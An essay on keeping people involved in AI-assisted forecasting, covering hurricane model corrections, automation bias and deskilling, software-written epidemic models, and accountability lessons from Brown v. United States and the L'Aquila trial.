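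Retraining a model cannot add detail that is missing from its data. No good three-dimensional dataset yet exists for training a model to predict hurricane intensity, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (2026). Satellites capture only parts of each storm, and detailed simulations contain errors.

The correction is the better choice for a service that needs only a storm's maximum wind, because it keeps AIFS's accurate tracks and matched a purpose-built model in 2025. A service that feeds the full wind map into other models needs a retrained AIFS. If ECMWF retrains AIFS to produce stronger storms, it will have to retrain the correction as well.

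### People as error catchers

A forecaster who sees a 60-knot forecast for a storm that aircraft have measured at 140 knots will discount it at once. Most faults are less obvious. In the snow example, a forecaster could have caught the error by laying a satellite image over the model's starting state, one of the checks Stuart and colleagues list that forecasters make.

River forecasting provides some evidence that people catch errors. A study of 50 sites in California and Nevada compared a US river forecast centre's forecasts with those of machine-learning models. The models received the rainfall that actually fell, while the centre used imperfect rainfall forecasts. The centre still did better, and its forecasters compensated for faulty rainfall inputs, according to PreventionWeb's *The value of forecasters-in-the-loop in real-time flood forecasting*. PreventionWeb says the centre was ahead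 at every range, but Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* says the machine-learning models could be better at very short ranges. The centre also used different river models, so rerunning its own system without the forecasters' changes would be a better test of the forecasters' contribution.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people may be bad at watching for errors. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch for failures. Even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

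The operator also has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal running, but has had little practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The argument applies only partly to weather forecasters, who get new outcomes to learn from every day, but it applies more strongly to rare events such as a corrupted starting state.

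### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but people can also rely on that output too little. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which people used automated forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school because of snow. Participants relied more on the better forecasts and made better decisions with them, but still relied on them too little.

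If yes-or-no forecasts are right 90% of the time and someone reverses one in ten of them at random, accuracy falls to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Reversing forecasts improves accuracy only if the person can pick out cases in which the forecasts are wrong more than half the time.

One possible remedy is to show people the data behind the forecast. Short found signs that this helped most when the forecast was less reliable. But a 2023 review of many experiments, which Short cites, found that such information reduced people's errors much more in routine use (an effect size of 1.02) than when the automation failed (0.44), which is when people most need help catching errors.

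### Do forecasters lose their skill?

In the 1970s, when automated guidance was becoming good enough to issue unchanged, the meteorologist Leonard Snellman worried that a forecaster could come to work, put the computer's forecast into words and go home without using any meteorology. He called this problem "meteorological cancer" in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977). The incentives encouraged it, because managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right.

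The evidence for the warning was weak. A set of Chicago forecasts got slightly worse over six years and then improved for two. Forecast charts from the national centre stopped improving after 1969, but the computer model had also stopped improving much. Snellman joked that an earlier improvement in the Chicago forecasts might have come from his leaving the office, and he admitted that more information was needed.

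There is still little good evidence from forecasting on whether people lose skill when they work with models. Showing a loss would require forecasters to work without the model from time to time. Scores of issued forecasts can't show it, because improvements in the models mask any decline in the forecasters' skill.

A medical study measured this more directly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, both before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

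The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. The doctors also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, which may have tired them. Spotting a growth on live video is a quick visual task, unlike weighing several models over an hour. The study is a good reason to test forecasters for loss of skill, but we cannot use it to estimate how much they lose.

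### Remedies and their results

Snellman's office tried scoring as a remedy. From December 1975 it compared each western forecast office's rain probabilities with the automated guidance, ranked the offices by how much they improved on it, and sent them the results every week. The forecasters' lead over the guidance had been shrinking since the guidance became routine in 1972, but it widened again in the scheme's first winter. Snellman called that winter's forecasts the best the region had ever issued. This is encouraging, but it was one winter with no comparison group, and the people who ran the scheme also reported its success.

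A related aviation trial showed that the choice of score matters. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of cases of cloud below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for the guidance, yet the weather service's standard scoring rated the two about equal. Hit rates ignore false alarms, so they don't prove that the forecasters were better overall. But low cloud closes airports, and the standard score didn't reflect the large difference in how many cases each predicted.

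Another remedy is to have people make their own forecast before they see the model's. This keeps them in practice and gives the service a record of how well they forecast alone. Results from other fields are mixed. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about food, including asking for their own answer first. As a group, the three methods reduced overreliance on the AI but did not eliminate it.

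In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first may therefore lead people to trust themselves too much instead of trusting the machine too much. Deciding first also takes time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer.

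A service without time to use this method on every forecast could use it for practice. Bainbridge recommended regular work by hand or on a simulator, but warned against adding artificial failures to a live system because operators would stop trusting it. A forecasting service could build a simulator from its archive. It could give forecasters old cases, some with a known fault such as the missing snow, and record how many faults they find and how many good forecasts they make worse. Repeating the exercise each year with new cases of similar difficulty would show whether their skill was declining.

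## Whether any forecasting system runs without people

A service needs to keep its forecasters in practice only if its forecasting system depends on them. The claim that no such system is purely automatic can mean three things, depending on the kind of automation it denies:

- automatic operation, in which no person acts between the arrival of the observations and the release of the forecast
- automatic development, in which no person builds, retrains or repairs the system
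- automatic goals, in which no person chooses what the system forecasts or how to measure its success

### What today's systems automate

Japan's earthquake early warning system already runs automatically. It detects the first, weaker waves of an earthquake, estimates how strong the shaking will be and sends a warning. The shaking may arrive within seconds, so nobody has time to check the warning first. On 8 August 2013, noise from a seabed instrument coincided with a tiny earthquake, and the system warned of violent shaking around Osaka and Nara that never came.

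Some weather models also turn observations into forecasts without human involvement. In 2025 Anna Allen and colleagues described Aardvark Weather, which uses neural networks for the whole process, including the starting state and the local forecast. The American system is not strictly automatic, because duty meteorologists can delete balloon data before the model uses them.

| System | Who acts during a run | Who builds and maintains it | Who chose its purpose and score |
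|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's earthquake early warning | Nobody | Engineers and seismologists | The Japan Meteorological Agency |
| ECMWF's AIFS, raw output | Usually nobody | Staff, who retrained it in 2026 | ECMWF |
| Official US hurricane forecast | A hurricane specialist | Forecasters and model developers | The US weather service |
| Google's epidemic models (described below) | Nobody | Software wrote the code, with people's ideas and checks | Google researchers, using a public contest's score |

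People still develop all of these systems and set their goals. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or disorganised inputs, heavy computation, complicated hardware and a goal that is hard to state precisely. Weather forecasting has well-organised inputs, and machine learning has made the computation much lighter. But the hardware still needs people, for example to repair a broken balloon launcher. The goal is also hard to state when people have to weigh one kind of error against another, as when ECMWF accepted larger errors in Arctic temperatures in return for sharper forecasts.

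Hardware is a practical obstacle to running without people, but machines can sometimes overcome it. Musslick and colleagues describe a robot called Adam that ran its own experiments on yeast and discovered what some of the yeast's genes do.

### Does machine learning remove judgment or move it?

Some climate scientists hoped that machine learning would make their models less dependent on personal judgment. In 2018 Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained a neural network to replace a climate model's treatment of clouds and other small-scale processes, to find out whether deep learning could offer an "objective, data-driven approach". Some philosophers of science reply that machine learning moves the subjective choices without removing them.

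The first thing people contribute is knowledge of the subject. Rasp's network could not reproduce a climate with seas 4°C warmer until the team trained it on simulations of such a climate, and someone had to know that a climate model would need those simulations.

Experts also contribute practical experience. In 2019 Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton reported that when they first connected a neural network to a global model, the values in the simulation ran out of control. They stabilised the simulation by removing upper-atmosphere temperature and humidity from the network's inputs, which they called a "rather crude human intervention". Such experience takes years to build, so a new method may at first depend on less well-tested judgment than the old one did.

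Finally, experts make value judgments. A network learns most about regions with plenty of data, which tend to be rich, so when experts decide that its forecasts are good enough to use, they are partly deciding whose forecasts matter.

Other sciences show the same reliance on experts. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a network to recognise skin cancer from about 129,000 images. Dermatologists supplied the labels and the classification of diseases, and the team tested the network on biopsy-confirmed cases. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and its designers built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network. Expert knowledge can enter through the training data, the design of the model or the test of its results. In hurricane forecasting, the best tracks that analysts reconstruct serve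 as both training data and test.

People made the choices in these cases, but software has since taken over some of them. A program derived the new cloud formula for the climate model ICON-A, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed ECMWF's hurricane correction under one scientist's direction. Moving a choice from hand tuning into a written loss function can also improve it, because others can inspect and change the function more easily than many small tuning decisions.

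Ratti, in *Phronesis and Automated Science*, goes further, claiming that some decisions in machine learning for biology "cannot be automated", including the choice of algorithm, the choice of input features and the balance between missing real cases and raising false alarms. In Ratti's view, these decisions need *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which people acquire through experience. Ratti argues that we cannot turn our intuitions into rules for a computer because we don't know how they work. Even if we could, Ratti adds, science as we know it is a human activity that depends on human minds and bodies.

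Our inability to state the rules for a task is a weak reason to think a computer cannot do it, because neural networks learn many such tasks. The point about human activity is harder to refute, but only because it comes close to making science human by definition. We could refuse to call a machine's work science even if it did everything a scientist does, but that would not help a weather service decide whether it could do without forecasters.

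### Humphreys's opposing view

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 2011 that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", the work of producing knowledge. He distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people and machines share the work, from an automated one, in which machines replace people.

In the hybrid scenario, people stay in charge by translating what the machine does into terms they understand. Humphreys thought that neural networks could make this translation impossible. People choose a network's general design, but training creates its internal representation of the world. The representation of one feature may be spread over many parts of the network, and each part may help represent many features. Some of these representations may match no human concept. A scientist can then use the network's answer without being able to judge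 the reasoning behind it.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, replies that this exaggerates the loss of control. Ratti adapts two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for control over autonomous systems such as weapons:

- Tracking: the system responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
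- Tracing: at least one scientist can explain, in the field's own terms, how the system reached its result.

Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and control increases as they are better met. The skin cancer network shows how tracking can fail. In 2018 some of its developers reported that it was more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure growths that worry them, so the ruler helped to predict the diagnosis without being a medical reason for it.

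Ratti objects to Humphreys that the harm from an opaque model depends on what scientists want from it. A cancer researcher who wants to know how a tumour develops needs a model whose parts correspond to genes and processes, but one who only wants to sort tumours into types can check the result against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti also objects that the internal representation is only part of the system, and that people still define the problem, prepare the data and decide what counts as good performance.

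The first objection is strong for short-range weather forecasts, because a service can soon check an opaque model's forecasts against what happened. It is weaker for climate projections, where scientists rely more on understanding why a model gives its result.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model lies between these cases. Its scores are a good reason to use it, but specialists still have little basis for overruling it in a particular storm.

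### Epidemic models written by software

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a direct test of how much model development software can do. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how it works:

1. People give a language model a description of the task, the data and a score to improve. They can add research ideas, or have software search for some.
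2. The language model writes a program, which runs in an isolated environment and receives a score.
3. A search procedure picks an earlier program to rewrite, favouring those with high scores but also giving less-explored ones a chance.
4. The language model rewrites that program, and the cycle repeats. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

Aygün and colleagues used ERA to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. Their benchmark was the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams into an ensemble. The hub scores a forecast on how wide its ranges are and how badly they miss. For a single range:

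interval score = width of range + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Here α is the forecast chance that the outcome falls outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so the distance between the outcome and the range is multiplied by 10. Suppose a model gives an 80% range of 80 to 120 admissions and 130 people are admitted. The score is 40 + 10 × 10, or 140. A wider range of 60 to 140 would have scored 80. With 110 admissions, the narrow range would have scored 40 and the wide one 80. The hub's weighted interval score combines the scores for 11 such ranges with the error of the median forecast, and lower is better.

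ERA's forecasts had an average score of 26 for the 2024–25 season, about 10% better than the hub ensemble's 29. The software selected a model for each period based on the preceding six weeks. But this was a hindcast, run with the data available on 1 May 2025, so ERA may have had an advantage from revisions to the hospital figures made after the hub's teams submitted their forecasts.

ERA also rebuilt eight of the teams' models from short public descriptions, and six of the new versions beat the originals. It then combined pairs of models into 26 hybrids, 11 of which beat both models they came from. In all, 14 strategies beat the hub's ensemble. The comparison covered only three weekly rounds of forecasts, and with so many strategies tested, some may have won by luck.

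This is strong evidence against part of Ratti's list. ERA chose algorithms and input features by trying hundreds of programs and keeping what worked, so it did not need practical wisdom for those decisions. But people had done much of the development. Human teams had invented most of the methods ERA combined, and Aygün and colleagues filtered proposed ideas and checked the code by hand.

People also chose the score, and their choice affects who benefits. The hub's score counts errors in numbers of patients, so large states dominate the average. Suppose a new model improves a large state's score from 200 to 180 but worsens a small state's from 5 to 15. The average falls from 102.5 to 97.5, so the search would rank the new model higher, even though health officials in the small state would prefer the old one. In the actual test, ERA's model beat the ensemble in most places, but a better average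 score doesn't guarantee that.

### Is "never purely automatic" a necessary truth?

The claim that no forecasting system runs without people is true by definition if the system includes the people who work with its models. It is almost as uninformative if any human contribution counts, however long ago, because by that standard a dishwasher isn't automatic either. To learn anything from the claim, we have to specify which people and which actions we mean.

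Whether a system runs without people depends on what we count as human involvement, and software development at Google is an example. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). People fully delegated 11.9% of code changes to AI agents in September 2026 and steered or contributed to the other 88% or so. A person also reviewed every change before release. The human share is therefore less than 25% if we count who wrote the code, about 88% if we count changes that someone helped to make, and 100% if we count review.

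These figures describe AI development rather than forecasting, but they are some of the best measurements of how far software can build software. In its safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research and concluded that people remain involved. But the fully delegated share had been only 7.5% in April, and if it kept growing as it has since then, it would double about every seven and a half months.

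OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the research.

The claim is therefore false for operation, as earthquake warnings show. It accurately describes the development of today's systems, but the evidence gives no reason to think it must stay true. People may also stay involved by choice. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that the chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that AI was helping to build better AI, but that Google would keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control.

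No existing forecasting system sets its own goals, and an organisation that publishes a forecast under its own name has normally decided what the forecast is for. But suppose a farmer tells an AI agent to protect an orchard, and the agent decides to build a frost forecast, chooses how to score it and acts on the results. The farmer chose the general aim but never asked for a forecast, so whether a person chose the forecast's purpose depends on whether that general aim counts.

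Musslick and colleagues give a different reason for keeping people involved in setting goals. What society needs from science changes, so people arguably ought to monitor whether research still meets those needs. This argument is about what we should automate, so it would still apply if machines could set goals perfectly well.

### Why involvement is not control

A person can take part in every forecast without controlling any of them. Suppose a forecaster has to approve automatic forecasts for 5,000 towns every hour. That leaves 0.72 seconds for each one, which is too little time to read it. The service could truthfully say that a person approves every forecast, but the forecasts would be almost the same without that person.

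More time would help only if the forecaster could also recognise a bad forecast and had the authority to change it. Even attentive people are poor at watching for rare faults. Ratti similarly argues that being "in the loop" does not imply that a person can influence or understand the system.

People can have control over a forecasting system without approving each forecast. Nobody at ECMWF has to approve each AIFS run, but staff decide which version to release, compare it with its predecessor and can withdraw it. Those decisions affect every later forecast. The engineers behind an earthquake warning system cannot stop a false alarm in the seconds available, but they can change how the software treats noisy instruments. A service can judge how much control someone has by asking what would have happened if that person had objected, and whether they had enough information to know when to object.

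People can also lose some control over their own aims. Ratti argues that machine learning pushes scientists towards the goals it serves best. In cancer research, it favours classification and prediction over explaining how the disease works, even if biologists value the explanation more. This change can happen without anyone deciding on it, because the new tools produce results for one kind of question and not for another.

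Epidemic forecasting faces a similar risk. ERA needs a score that a computer can calculate, and Aygün and colleagues distinguish this kind of work from research into causes. Many of ERA's best hybrids drew on seasonal averages and recent trends. Such a model may predict next week's admissions very well but be unable to estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent. If a health department funded only the models with the best scores, it could gradually lose the ability to estimate such effects, even if people chose the score, checked the code and approved every forecast.

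## Deciding who answers for a forecast

Many people share control of a forecasting system, so it may be unclear who should answer for a forecast that fails. "Who was responsible?" can mean who caused the error, who could have corrected it, who has to explain it or who is legally liable for the damage. Suppose a weather service forecasts light winds for a harbour, a gale arrives instead and a crane collapses. The answers could be four different parties:

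- Cause: a maintenance contractor had fitted a faulty pressure sensor to a buoy, and its readings put the storm in the wrong place in the model's starting state.
- Power to correct: the company that runs the model had software that flagged the readings, so its staff could have blocked the buoy and run the forecast again.
- Duty to explain: the weather service issued the forecast under its own name, so the public expects an explanation from it.
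- Legal liability: a private firm had sold the harbour a tailored version of the forecast, under a contract that promised compensation for a missed gale.

Blaming the weather service would leave the faulty sensor in place. Suing the private firm would pay for the crane but give the modelling company no reason to change how it handles flagged data.

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a forecast and bear the consequences of its errors. The consequences can include a public inquiry, a lost contract or a lawsuit. Errors in public forecasts rarely have legal consequences in the United States. In the 1980s, for example, the families of three fishermen who died in a storm sued over the forecast and lost.

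### Brown v. United States

Around noon on Friday 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the Fairwind and the Sea Fever, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 100 miles offshore. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts described what followed in *Brown v. United States* (1984). The National Weather Service had forecast winds of 20–30 knots that night and 10–20 knots on Saturday. It issued its first gale warning early on Saturday morning, when the boats were already in the gale and could not turn back because the wind was coming from the direction of home. By 11:00 it was forecasting 40–50 knots, but the Sea Fever's captain estimated the wind at 70–80 knots. The Fairwind sank and three of its crew died. A fourth man died after the sea threw him from the Sea Fever.

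Wind readings from the government's weather buoy on Georges Bank had become unreliable in September. The national centre that processed the data kept logging the readings but stopped sending them to forecasters. Staff planned to install a new buoy in January, and a temporary substitute had drifted away and disappeared. The project manager admitted that he had not asked whether anyone was available to repair the old buoy.

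Representatives of three of the dead men sued the government for negligence. They had to show that the government owed the fishermen a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the deaths by doing so. Judge Joseph Tauro agreed on all three points. The weather service had encouraged fishermen to rely on its forecasts, and Tauro found it unreasonable to leave the buoy unrepaired through the autumn without telling them.

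On causation, Tauro relied on a meteorologist, William Haggard, who testified that the weather service had placed the storm's centre 90 to 150 miles from its true position. Haggard said that with the buoy's wind data, forecasters would have seen the mistake and could have issued a storm warning at 10:39 on Friday night. The Sea Fever's captain said he would have turned back if he had received a warning by 11:00. The court awarded more than $1.25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1986).

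Haggard's evidence was weakened because he reconstructed the weather maps after the event, when he knew where the storm had gone. Giving other forecasters that evening's data, with and without the buoy's winds, and comparing their forecasts would have been more convincing. The government also argued that the buoy had been working properly at the time. If so, the error came from withholding good readings, and repairing the buoy would not have helped unless somebody also resumed sending them.

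In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit overturned the award without settling that question. It relied on the discretionary function exception. People can sue the US government only where it has agreed to let them. Congress allowed many negligence claims in 1946, but it excluded claims about decisions that officials have discretion to make, even if they abuse that discretion. The fishermen's case fell under a separate law on maritime claims, and the court applied the same exception there.

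Tauro had compared the buoy to a lighthouse. In *Indian Towing*, a 1955 case, the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on one, the Coast Guard had to keep the light working or warn them that it had failed. Tauro similarly reasoned that installing a buoy was a policy choice but maintaining it was not.

The appeals court rejected the comparison between the buoy and a lighthouse. A lighthouse that is on the official list but has gone dark misleads sailors about a present fact. The weather service had not told anyone that the buoy was reporting winds, and the fishermen had relied on a prediction that drew on many sources. If a court could decide that one buoy was essential, it could also decide that the service needed more computers or staff. The judges added that people rely on every public service, so a duty based on reliance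 alone would eliminate almost all of the exception.

The argument about resources is strong, since courts are badly placed to set a weather service's budget, but it fits the facts less well. Tauro had found that nobody checked whether a repair was possible, which is hard to describe as weighing priorities. A different appeals court had ruled in 1985 that once the Coast Guard marks a hazard with a buoy, it has to mark the hazard adequately. The judges in *Brown* replied that under such a rule, officials who feared large damages might install no buoy at all.

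The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's filing in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, other courts have since protected the weather service in the same way, including in a case over a missing riptide warning. Courts have occasionally ruled against the government, as in 1982, when an Indiana court found it liable for failing to predict a storm. The parties settled that case during the appeal.

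The owner of the Sea Fever settled with the family of the man lost from the boat. Their claim was about the owner's own negligence and the boat's condition. The district court refused to let the owner recover the settlement money from the government.

The families had also argued that the service should have announced that it lacked the buoy's wind data. The appeals court replied that the government's policy was not to reveal the basis of its forecasts, and called this a "highly reasonable choice". The service therefore owed the fishermen neither compensation nor an explanation. For anyone designing a forecasting system, the missing explanation is the more serious problem, because a service can learn from an error without paying compensation, but it has to find out why the error happened.

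### The L'Aquila trial

The Italian case was about what officials and experts told the public. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, since December 2008. After one of about magnitude 4 on 30 March 2009, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, Guido Bertolaso, called experts from the national Major Risks Commission to a meeting the next day. Six scientists and engineers attended, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the department's technical section. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

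Prosecutors accused the seven men of assessing the earthquake risk in a vague and ineffective way and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). This had allegedly persuaded people to stay indoors despite months of tremors. The charge listed 37 deaths and five injured survivors. Prosecutors did not accuse the men of failing to predict the earthquake.

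The seven men's statements differed widely. One passage in the charge described a strong earthquake like that of 1703 as unlikely in the short term, though impossible to rule out. De Bernardinis went much further in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting, saying scientists had told him there was "no danger" because the small earthquakes were steadily releasing energy. Most seismologists consider that claim wrong, according to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* (2012).

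In *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Scotti explains how Judge Marco Billi reached his verdict. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but he reasoned that science could not rule one out either and that the law required the commission to assess the risk. In his view, the experts had made people far too certain they were safe.

Billi also had to connect the experts' words to particular deaths. He asked relatives and friends what each victim had done during earlier tremors, whether the victim knew the commission's conclusions and whether he or she then behaved differently. He excluded some deaths. One elderly woman had always slept near the door during tremors, but her roof fell too suddenly for this to have saved her.

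The method was sensible, but the evidence was weak. Witnesses described other people's reasons more than two years later, when they already knew the outcome. Their accounts could not reliably show what each victim would have done after a more careful message.

In October 2012 Billi convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested (Physics World, *L'Aquila verdict quashed*). In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It upheld his conviction for 13 deaths and cleared him of responsibility for 16 others (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). The Supreme Court confirmed the experts' acquittals on 20 November 2015 (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*). It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics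 Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

The higher courts judged the scientific assessment separately from the public message. They found the commission's work substantially correct and held De Bernardinis liable for what he had told people. The legal scholar Domenico Notaro explains the ruling in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, a discussion by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017). Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the ruling seemed an appropriate criminal outcome, but that scientists also had to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

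A later civil case over the deaths of seven students ended differently. The appeal court in L'Aquila ruled that the state owed their families nothing because there was no certain evidence that the official reassurances had affected what the students did, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*. The court also ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs.

### Three explanations of why blame goes missing or lands on the wrong person

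In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of "many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems, which large teams build partly from other people's components. Thompson argued that officials can still answer for their own contributions. To keep people accountable for computer systems, Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care and, for some software, liability without proof of negligence.

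In *Brown*, one office supervised the buoys, a private company repaired them, the Coast Guard supplied ships, a national centre processed the data and forecasters in Boston used it. Tauro could still trace the decision not to repair the buoy to its project manager. The families lost because the government was immune, and they would have lost even if one person had run the whole system.

The idea fits L'Aquila better. Notaro argues that criminal law works badly for collective disorganisation, in which harm results from a chain of tasks divided among many people. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* criticised the first verdict for relying on "collective responsibility", and the prosecution for never making clear whether the meeting, the press conference or the interview had caused the deaths. The higher courts dealt with much of this problem by looking at what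 each man had said.

Even so, the trial covered only some of the people who contributed to the deaths. In a separate civil case, relatives of victims killed by collapsing buildings sued a builder's heirs, two ministries and the city council over irregular construction and poor oversight, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024).

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and foresee what it will do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could foresee or control. It would then be unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame.

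Neither court case had such a gap, because no learning machine was involved and people could easily foresee that a broken wind sensor or a reassuring interview might mislead the public. *Brown* left the families without a legal remedy for a different reason.

Machine-learned weather models come closer, because nobody can fully explain their individual forecasts. But an agency can often foresee how a model tends to fail, even if it can't foresee a particular error. ECMWF knew, for example, that AIFS made hurricanes too weak, so anyone who issued the model's raw wind forecast as a warning could reasonably have to answer for doing so.

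If a model fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, perhaps nobody deserves blame the first time. An agency can still have a duty to explain the failure and put it right, much as a shop replaces a faulty kettle that it did not make.

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, blame can wrongly fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. She called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the human in an automated system absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

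De Bernardinis had far more control over his statement than a crumple zone implies, although he was the public face of the reassurance and the only defendant whose conviction survived. He chose what to say in the interview, which he gave before the experts had met. The prosecutor Romolo Como complained that the appeal verdict "puts all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection". The stronger objection to the outcome is that others helped to shape the message. Billi had described the meeting as part of a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso.

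*Brown* is not an example either, because the courts did not blame the forecasters who worked without the buoy's winds. The risk is greater for a forecaster who has to approve thousands of automatic forecasts an hour. Hurricane specialists are in between. They have the time and authority to override DeepMind's model, and their names appear on the center's forecast discussions, but they seldom have good evidence that the model is wrong about a particular storm. It would be unfair to judge them by one bad outcome rather than by their records of what they knew and why they followed or rejected the model.

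### Public forecasts from company models

Public agencies now issue forecasts under their own names with help from companies' models, as the US National Hurricane Center does with DeepMind's. Agencies have long used each other's models, but a company may also change or withdraw its model for commercial reasons.

In February 2026, Wallace Hogsett of the hurricane center described AI models as guidance for forecasters, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting*. The center and its partners had tested the models before using them in operational decisions. Hogsett said experts had to stay "in the loop" to evaluate new tools and give the public a coherent message, and that lives would be at greater risk without those experts. *Beyond the forecast* (Ramsdale, 2026), from the Met Office, also defended the importance of human expertise in the age of AI.

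Andrew Tupper, head of early warning services at the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, said in September that AI cannot be accountable because "You can't take AI to court", according to Fiji Sun's *'Don't switch your brain off'* (2026). He wants governments to designate an official agency for each kind of warning and give it the best available technology. Otherwise, he worries, a community could receive five contradictory forecasts from apps and social media as a cyclone approaches.

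A designated agency gives people one place to look for a warning and one body to question afterwards. It doesn't guarantee a legal remedy, because *Brown* shows that suing the US weather service is usually futile too. In the United States, accountability for forecasts depends mainly on published scores and on questions from legislators and the press. These work only if the agency has kept enough evidence to answer.

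Hogsett's statement, like Tupper's, makes clear whose name goes on the forecast, but not how much control the agency has over a company's model. That control depends partly on the agency's agreement with the company. The hurricane center publishes scores for Google's model, and Hogsett described the testing but not the terms on which Google supplies the forecasts.

The WMO has set out some general principles. Jean and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that models from outside developers should be open, transparent and traceable, and that developers should respect the "single authoritative voice" of national weather services. The WMO was then still working out how companies would contribute to its international forecasting system. Jean and colleagues expected that some routine forecasts might become fully automatic, but that experts would probably keep checking warnings that protect lives.

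An agreement that puts these principles into practice would have to answer some ordinary questions:

- How much notice must the company give before it changes the model, and will the old version keep running for comparison?
- Who stores each forecast and the version of the model that made it?
- Whom can the agency call during a storm, and how quickly must they respond?
- May the agency publish the model's errors?
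- What happens if the company withdraws the model in the middle of a season?
- Who pays if a defect in the model causes damage?

The last answer matters because the exception in *Brown* protects the government. A company would need its own defence, such as a disclaimer or evidence that it had followed the government's instructions. Agencies may have good reasons to keep prices or security details private, but they should publish the answers about changes, records and errors, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the agency could have corrected a bad forecast.

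### An owner for every step

Each step in a forecasting system needs one owner with the power to correct it. Someone who had to explain a step but couldn't change it would take the blame for errors they had no power to correct. Owners should record important decisions when they make them, as forecasters should with overrides. Scoring every stage shows whose step to examine first.

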